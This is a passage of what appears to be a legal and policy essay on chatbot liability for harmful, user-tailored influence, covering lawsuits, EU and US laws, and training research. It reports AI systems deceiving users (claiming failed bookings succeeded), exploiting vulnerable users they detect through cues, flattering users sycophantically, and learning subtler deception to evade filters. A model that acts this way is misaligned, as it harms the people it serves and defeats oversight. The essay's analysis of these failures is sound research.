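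OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April (Fortune, 2026). On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They allege that the company knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They also claim that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

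The complaint that OpenAI never made the phone call would probably fail as a claim of aiding and abetting, because under *Taamneh* a failure to act is rarely enough. It fits negligence better, if a court finds that OpenAI had a duty to people who never used ChatGPT. In the Florida shooting suit, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It can't easily rely on that defence here, because its staff had debated this account. But the staff could have taken the danger seriously and still been unsure about it, since novelists and frightened teenagers also describe shootings.

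The San Francisco stalking case involves more specific warnings and more active help. A woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her, wrote false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, and encouraged him to send her death threats. He passed the reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The court found him incompetent to stand trial, and a mental health facility later released him.

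According to her complaint, OpenAI's automatic systems flagged and deactivated his account in August 2025 under the category "Mass Casualty Weapons," and a human reviewer restored it the next day although the logs included the names of people he was targeting. She says she also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and the company failed to act. She sued on 9 April 2026. OpenAI says it suspended the account the day before, when it first learned of the situation.

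On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order is meant to prevent future harm, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI intended the past harm. It also restricts one person's access for a few weeks without changing anyone else's answers, so it threatens free speech much less than a rule about what models may discuss would.

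If the woman can prove what she alleges, this is the stronger case for liability. A human reviewer had seen the logs, the victim had complained, and the model was writing the material he used against her. A company that restores an account in those circumstances does more than fail to stop a wrong. Volokh's point about developers that ignore warnings of a libel applies at least as strongly to a warning about a particular victim.

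### The cost of looking for danger

A duty to act on notice leaves open how closely a company must monitor conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent thoughts they will never act on, partly because no one else is listening. McHugh suggests AI could become a Big Brother that watches every conversation, and doubts that closer monitoring would prevent attacks. After the Canadian shooting, BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* raised the question of how to protect the public without exposing individuals to surveillance by companies and governments.

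False alarms would be a serious problem even with a good scanner. Suppose 100 of the day's 100 million conversations reveal a real plan to hurt somebody, and a scanner catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, roughly a thousand for every real plan. Employees would have to read every flagged conversation to find the 99, and if the company sent them all to the police, officers would visit many people who had been venting or writing fiction. Some users in real distress might then stop talking to the chatbot, including those it would have persuaded to get help.

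These drawbacks don't apply equally to every duty. Acting on a victim's complaint requires no general monitoring, because the victim supplies the warning. Once a company has scanned a conversation and a reviewer has read it, most of the privacy loss has already happened, so privacy is a weak reason to ignore what the reviewer found. Telling the police is a further intrusion and should have a higher threshold than suspending an account. A duty to search everyone's conversations for unreported dangers is the hardest to justify.

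Ochoa explains that under copyright law, websites hosting users' files can avoid damages by promptly removing infringing material once they know of it, but the statute doesn't require them to monitor for it. A similar rule for chatbots would give developers a reason to scan conversations less than they do now, since a company that doesn't scan receives fewer warnings. The doctrine of wilful blindness might cover a company that switched off its scanner to avoid liability, but it would be unfair to apply it to one that had promised users private conversations from the start.

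Complaints can also be false. Henderson and colleagues note that people have abused the copyright system to remove material they had no right to remove, and a vindictive former partner could similarly try to get someone's account blocked. Judge Kahn also ordered OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers copies of the man's chat logs by 17 April. That may have been necessary to protect her, but a developer shouldn't hand over such records just because someone complains.

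## Laws that already limit how chatbots influence individuals

Courts may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done about the accounts it flagged. Legislatures can impose duties without settling whether a chatbot's reply is speech, advice or part of a product, and several have. Few of their laws mention tailoring. Most apply when the user is a child, the conversation turns to suicide, or the app offers companionship.

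### The European ban on manipulation

The broadest rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both cover releasing a system, putting it into service and using it, so they can apply to a developer as well as an operator that builds on its model. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, including the United States.

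Under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, a regulator has to show that the system used a subliminal technique or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. The technique must have distorted someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must have caused, or been reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

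Scott Winters lives in Florida, but his allegations are a useful test of the ban. The harm is plain, and he could say that he would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT's reassurance. The technique is harder to establish, because "purposefully" suggests that someone planned it, and nobody claims that OpenAI planned to keep him from going. But the article also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. A regulator would still have to argue that calling him brave was manipulation and not just bad advice.

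The Commission's guidelines on these bans do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. That seems right, since a user's profile added little to persuasion in the experiments. The guidelines are not binding, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

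Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and thereby distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique, so it would be easier to apply than Article 5(1)(a) to a companion app that had persuaded a child to hide an illness from his parents. Maria's tax debt might count as an economic situation, but the article does not mention grief or loneliness, so a recently widowed man who talks to a companion app every night would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

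Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with enforcement due to start on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed the list of bans in May, when member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities. Most of the states that took part saw no need to change the list. Companies, charities and individuals who answered a public consultation repeatedly raised AI companions and mental health chatbots. The Commission replied that the most harmful ones might already be illegal under Article 5(1)(a) and (b), though it had no enforcement decisions to support that reading, and promised to watch them closely.

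### Testing for manipulation before release

A separate part of the EU's AI Act applies to training. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." Developers can show that they have done so by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary to sign. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

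The code describes the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It particularly highlights multi-turn conversations in which people can't easily detect the influence. A signatory has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, then test the model and act if the risk exceeds that level.

Such tests could catch an accidental change like the one that made the later GPT-4o more persuasive. They are less certain to catch chatbot behavior like that in Adam Raine's case, because the code focuses on influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model could pass a test of political persuasion and still agree with a suicidal teenager. A developer that took the code seriously would test for both, but the code's wording does not clearly require this.

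### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. Tailoring a chatbot to its user therefore helps determine whether the law applies, but the law does not restrict tailoring. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal remarks and refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). They must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and the attorney general can seek penalties that help fund suicide prevention, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025).

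California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. A legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), describes the law's aim as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots." But the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), does not ban any manipulative techniques. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. For users it knows are minors, it must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break and provide some protection from sexual material.

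SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, though this is not obvious. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but ChatGPT does much more than that. It also remembers users, and many of them confide in it, which probably brings it within the law's definition. The law puts the duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, but a developer that only supplies the model for another company's companion app would not have these duties.

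Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They don't have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, but they still have to show that the missing notice or protocol caused their injury.

In September 2026 California went further for children, with a law named after Adam Raine. It imposes time limits on minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that California will also require developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The assessment is the requirement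 most likely to affect training, because a company that finds its model flatters distressed teenagers is unlikely to fix the problem by adding a pop-up. Parental alerts will help some families, but a teenager who is afraid of his parents may stop telling the chatbot anything.

### New York's limit on memory and flattery

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter New York law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. It bars companies from offering minors twelve features, including flattery or sycophancy, personal opinions, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms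 trained on unlawfully obtained data.

One item limits profile tailoring by barring the chatbot from using facts about a child's health, well-being or personal life that the child revealed more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. The chatbot may still adapt to what the child has said in the current session.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been making herself sick after meals. On Tuesday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that fact to keep her talking, but it is also not allowed to use it to avoid suggesting a diet, which is a serious drawback. A narrower rule against using a child's disclosures to sell to her or prolong the conversation would have kept most of the benefit. Utah has a rule closer to this for mental health chatbots, whose suppliers may not use what a user types to choose or customise advertisements for other products.

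New York's law will also affect adults. A company may offer the twelve features only to users it has established are not minors, and it can't rely on a user's word about her age. An adult who declines the age check will get the children's version. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, a chatbot that tells a 17-year-old which of two poems is better has arguably given a personal opinion.

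### Laws aimed at what developers build

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, regulates development directly. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime. The prohibition covers developers at the training stage, regardless of the user's age or whether the conversation is public or private. But the intent requirement is again a problem, because a developer that merely rewards a model for agreeing with users does not intend to encourage suicide.

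Tennessee considered broader restrictions but did not adopt them. One bill, described in Legilist's *SB 1493* (2026), would have made it a Class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, provide emotional support, or act as a companion. In April 2026, legislators replaced the bill's entire text with a study due by the end of January 2027. They did the same to a proposal, described in Legilist's *SB 1700* (2026), to keep minors away from companion chatbots capable of manipulating them or prioritizing validation over their safety.

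A third Tennessee bill created the crime of "coercive suicide." The version summarised in BillTrack50's *TN HB1951* (2026) would have applied it to the owner of an AI system that encouraged someone to die, but legislators removed the AI provisions before passing the bill, according to 3B Media's *Coercive Suicide Prevention Bill Signed Into Law by Governor Lee* (2026). The new felony carries up to 12 years in prison and requires that the offender knew the victim had expressed suicidal intent. Tennessee therefore now punishes a person for encouragement that would fall outside the law if it came from a chatbot.

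The state did pass a ban on presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. It covers anyone who "develops or deploys" such a system, and LexBlog reports that one senator worried this wording could apply to developers independently. He read the wording correctly, and applying the ban to developers seems reasonable, since they can train a model not to claim a licence.

Congress has done little. As introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and fine anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. That standard would fit a company that had measured its chatbot's failure rate and ignored it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would let people sue in federal court over AI systems as defective products. Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge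 state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds, as Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains.

### Britain and China

In England and Wales, section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to do something that is capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and is intended to do so, even if nobody attempts suicide. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The speaker need not know who the listener is, so the offence can cover a website as well as a private message. Minnesota's ban on assistance, by contrast, covers only speech aimed at one individual. Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offence for serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years.

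Someone who built a chatbot to push people towards suicide could face prosecution under these laws. Both offences require intention, so they don't cover a developer whose model does this by accident. The laws don't regulate training as such.

China's internet regulator took almost the opposite approach in draft rules it published for comment in December 2025, which covered AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would have forbidden providers to design these services to replace social contact, control users' minds or encourage addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also set requirements for training data. It comes closer than any of the American laws to regulating emotional influence itself, but it relies on a state that also dictates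 the political content of chatbots' replies.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Training or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Manipulative technique and significant harm | Developers and operators | Release and use |
| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | Age, disability, or social or economic situation | Developers and operators | Release and use |
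| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Large-scale manipulation by a highly capable model | Developers that sign | Both |
| New York, 2025 | In force | Companionship | Company offering the chatbot | Deployment |
| California SB 243 | In force | Companionship; extra duties for known minors | Company offering the chatbot | Deployment |
| California's Raine law | Signed in September | Age; threats of self-harm | Company offering the chatbot | Mainly deployment |
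| New York, 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Age, unless the company has verified an adult | Company offering the chatbot | Deployment, though compliance may need retraining |
| Texas | In force | Intention to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Anyone who develops or deploys the system | Both |
| UK offences | In force | Intention to encourage suicide or serious self-harm | Anyone with that intention | Neither as such |
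| China's draft rules | Published in December 2025 | Human-like emotional interaction | Service providers | Both |

### The First Amendment objection

In the United States, opponents argue that many of these rules are unconstitutional. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* objects, on behalf of developers and users, to blanket age checks, time limits and forced lockouts, and notes that courts have blocked several similar social media laws. It also criticizes a New York bill that would have shut down certain companion bots for 24 hours after any sign of possible self-harm. That criticism is fair, because the lockout would start just when the user was in trouble. FIRE's complaint that SB 243 restricts vaguely defined "rewarding" features no longer applies, because the enacted law has no such restriction.

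In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to any law that regulates a chatbot's message, including messages about self-harm, and to strike down most such laws. Rules on privacy, disclosure and age verification would face an easier test if they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. He would also apply strict scrutiny to lawsuits over a chatbot's design, including *Garcia*.

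Under that approach, most of SB 243's notices look fairly safe, but New York's ban on giving minors personal opinions is at serious risk of being struck down. New York's ban on promoting suicide to minors also regulates a message, so Lyons would probably expect it to fail, though a court might accept that protecting children from that message is a compelling interest and that no milder rule would work.

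Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that chatbots deserve much less free speech protection than social media. He reasons that people debate each other on social media, while chatbots are interactive services that respond to individual users. He relies on a remark in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the case did not concern "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online."

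Thayer treats that remark as partly answering a question it left open. A week before his article appeared, the Supreme Court had protected a counselor's highly individual conversations in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Thayer's argument about anonymity is even weaker. The company keeps a transcript that a court can order it to hand over, yet he says users have little to fear from identifying themselves because nobody is there to judge them.

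Thayer recommends accounts, age checks, parental oversight and disclosure, and advises legislators to avoid rules based on content. These proposals don't depend on the argument about individual users. Lyons thinks similar rules have a real chance of surviving in court. Thayer and Lyons disagree about how much protection chatbots have, but legislators who followed either would write similar laws. New York's legislators wrote a different kind of law.

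New York's limit on chatbot memory is the hardest of its rules to classify. It looks like a privacy rule, which would help it survive a First Amendment challenge. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to tailor sales pitches to each doctor. The majority wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." A court could still uphold New York's rule because it protects children and restricts every use of the information, while Vermont singled out marketing and let others use the same records. However, that breadth also stops a chatbot from remembering in a later conversation that a child is ill.

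## How training can produce influence fitted to the user

New York's law will bar companies from offering flattering chatbots to children, but a company can build one without meaning to. If a developer rewards its model for replies that users like, the model may learn to tell each user what they want to hear, even if nobody instructs it to flatter or decides which users to influence.

### How approval turns into agreement

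Suppose Maria tells a chatbot she is fairly sure the tax office ignores small late payments. She is wrong, and the chatbot could correct her or reassure her. In a common form of post-training, people rate replies like these, and the developer trains a reward model to predict the ratings. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters slightly prefer reassurance, the reward model learns that preference, and the adjustment strengthens it in the chatbot's replies.

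Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how much training amplifies sycophancy. In their idealised version of training, the developer multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose that before training the model falsely reassures Maria 20% of the time, and that reassuring replies score one point more than corrections. After training, it falsely reassures her about 40% of the time if β is 1, and about 65% if β is 2. But if the model almost never reassured her before training, there is very little to amplify.

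A model that tends to agree already fits its influence to the user, because it will reassure Maria and also confirm another user's fear that paying a day late means prison. Training can also teach the model to treat different kinds of people differently. If anxious users approve of comfort and blunt ones approve of correction, the model can learn both responses and the cues for when to use each. Rewarding continued use could have the same effect. If a developer scored replies by whether the user came back the next day, training would strengthen whatever brought each kind of user back, which might be good advice for one person and dependence for another.

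Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on ratings should therefore make a model less sycophantic on most of these questions.

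No users took part in that test. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since a rater who holds a mistaken belief will like having it confirmed. They haven't tested this, but the possibility is worrying because a thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people who asked the questions.

### Simulated users who could be exploited

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta. Another AI model wrote nearly 130,000 opening situations. A second copy of Llama played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated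 sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and retrained the model on both groups.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through. It agreed with extreme political views. When users hesitated over something risky, such as gambling for the first time, it left out the drawbacks. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged theft and drug use. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, asked about taking medication from work to sell for gambling money. The model replied, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

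All the simulated users in that version rewarded such replies, which the researchers admit is unrealistic for therapy. They therefore reran the therapy setting with only some "gameable" users, meaning users whose approval harmful replies could win. The rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while advising the others properly. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a memory note, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

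In a follow-up, the researchers made half of the users gameable and varied the clue to which users these were. In one version the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red but not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility. In another version there was no note, and the opening message gave only subtle hints. The model could not reliably tell users apart after one message, but it could after two turns. When both groups sent identical opening messages, so that only later messages could distinguish them, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

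The same kind of reward produced both profile tailoring and in-conversation adaptation. The colour result is more surprising, because it means a saved fact can become a cue for exploiting a weakness without revealing that weakness. The 20% figure means that people who would never have rewarded the harmful advice also received it.

These experiments show that training can produce targeting, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users, and real vulnerable people may not give such consistent clues. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, so it was not limited to one small model.

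Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Even if it did, a court looking for intent in this model's reasoning would mostly find apparent concern for the user.

### Safety data and filters

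The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix public safety datasets into the training data. The therapy model stayed harmful even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. It did score better on standard safety tests, so a developer that relied on those scores would have thought it was fixing the problem.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of retraining. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of making one, which was harder to detect. This happened even though the researchers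 had told GPT-4o-mini that hiding errors counted as deception. In therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model, presumably because nothing in the tests marked the user as gameable. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations from training, which normally only the developer can do. Outside testers may therefore be unable to find the problem, which is a strong reason to make the developer responsible for looking for it.

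### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened to real users in 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun to flatter people and was also "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions." An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

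The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. In some cases saved memory made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The problem occurred even though OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

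Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off," but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision the company later called wrong. User approval had also helped to cause the sycophancy.

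This is the best evidence that rewarding approval can cause trouble outside a simulation, but it is only OpenAI's early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The assessment also doesn't show that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users.

OpenAI publicly promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch, and that promise may matter in court. Some weeks after the withdrawal, ChatGPT allegedly praised Scott Winters for staying away from hospital. If he can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such a reply.

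### Memory and long conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who asked 90 questions on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writers of those posts to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

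| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than tens of thousands of words of conversation. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Conversation length also had some effect of its own, since unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. The students' conversations were real, but the conflicts weren't their own, and an AI judge classified the replies. The study therefore measures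 how models respond to a person's history, not how their advice affects the person.

The students themselves rated a separate set of political explanations from two of the models. The conversation history brought a model's explanations closer to a student's views only if the model could work out those views. The difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of memory. The researchers tested three commercial memory systems on synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the user's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems. With the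 other two, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. On science and medical questions the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes often kept the user's mistake and left out the correction. For example, a memory system might record that Maria thinks late payments carry no penalty, but not that the chatbot told her otherwise. With Mem0, the results were almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake or pushed back. But when the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Notes about correct beliefs also led models to fix many of their own errors, so memory seems to make a model more likely to agree with the user, right or wrong.

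GPT-5.1 hardly changed in Jain and colleagues' study, while the slightly newer GPT-5.2 changed a great deal with Mem0. A model that is barely affected by one kind of memory may therefore be strongly affected by another. This makes responsibility harder to assign, because an operator can add its own memory system to a model that its developer tested without one.

### Training a model to persuade

A developer can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues report doing this in stages. They started with a small Llama model that had most of its refusals removed. It still refused some requests to be persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds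 than the other. To test each stage, they had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, written by the model at one of the stages, by GPT-4, or as a neutral comparison.

Training on persuasive examples raised the average shift in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. The final stage, training on preference pairs, raised it to 0.185, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pairs came from the same dataset as the examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. They also recorded which argument had shifted readers' opinions rather than which reply a user had liked. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that training on preferences amplifies influence.

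GPT-4's texts worked no better than the neutral text, although the researchers had asked for persuasive texts tailored to each reader's age, politics and values. That fits the earlier evidence that profiles add little to the persuasiveness of a single message, but the study didn't test tailoring directly, since every model received the profiles. The study wasn't preregistered, and its data broke some assumptions of the planned analysis, which makes the exact numbers less reliable. Still, its main result agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that post-training can change how persuasive a model is.

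### Persuasion nobody asked for

Most chatbot users haven't asked to be persuaded. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) examined 6,000 simulated everyday conversations based on Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. An AI model labelled each reply using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. When five models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human replies to the same Reddit posts.

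The figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones, and giving someone reasons is very different from manipulating them. Chatbot replies also tend to be long, which leaves room for more techniques, and the audit didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Poungpeth and colleagues found that the models' techniques varied by topic. Encouragement, for example, appeared in 53.1% of mental health replies and 19.6% of all replies. The techniques varied much less with the simulated user's style, whether that person was arguing, venting or asking for facts. The researchers therefore found little sign that models choose techniques to suit the individual, although such broad labels could miss differences in how a model uses the same technique on two people.

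Qwen3, a Chinese model, used more emotional appeals and affirmation than Claude Sonnet 4, which relied more on logic and evidence. Someone who confides in Qwen3 about depression will probably get more validation than someone who confides in Claude, and neither user chose that. The difference most likely comes from the developers' training decisions, including what to reward.

### Rewards that look past the first reaction

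One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. For the other, an AI model first simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacked the 8K resolution they needed, and the customer then rated the conversation. This second version can't earn a better rating by overselling the television, because its claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

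The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real participants. Immediately after the conversation, satisfaction was about equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary assistant and 3.69 for the other. Once participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ordinary assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64% with the ordinary assistant and 23% with the other. A developer who looked only at the first ratings could not have told which assistant gave better advice.

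This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because it includes real people and measures whether the advice served them. But participants chose from set questions and read prepared replies, and a missing feature on a television is easy to check. Simulating what happens to someone like Winters over several weeks of bad medical advice would be much harder, though even a rough simulation might have included the possibility that he was seriously ill.

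Another proposal is to leave engagement out of the reward. None of these studies compares otherwise identical models trained with and without engagement in the reward. The nearest evidence is the GPT-4o withdrawal, which concerned approval ratings, not time spent. Excluding engagement seems sensible because it is a poor measure of good advice. But it wouldn't be enough, since raters with no interest in keeping users online may still prefer agreement.

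Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In Maria's case, a penalty of one point would cancel the advantage of reassuring her and return the rate to 20%. They prove that their penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use the penalty, a developer would have to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when a reply agrees with them, which is difficult when the reply agrees only by what it leaves out.

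Training on whole conversations is the remedy with the least evidence behind it. When Williams and colleagues rewarded their model over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the model was not much more harmful than when rewarded over fewer steps. They weren't testing this as a remedy, and they expect better methods of training on long conversations to make manipulation more effective if models are still rewarded for user approval. The case for testing models on whole conversations is much stronger, because Williams and colleagues' model needed a second turn to recognise some gameable users, and a test with one message could have missed the targeting.

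### Limits on what memory may influence

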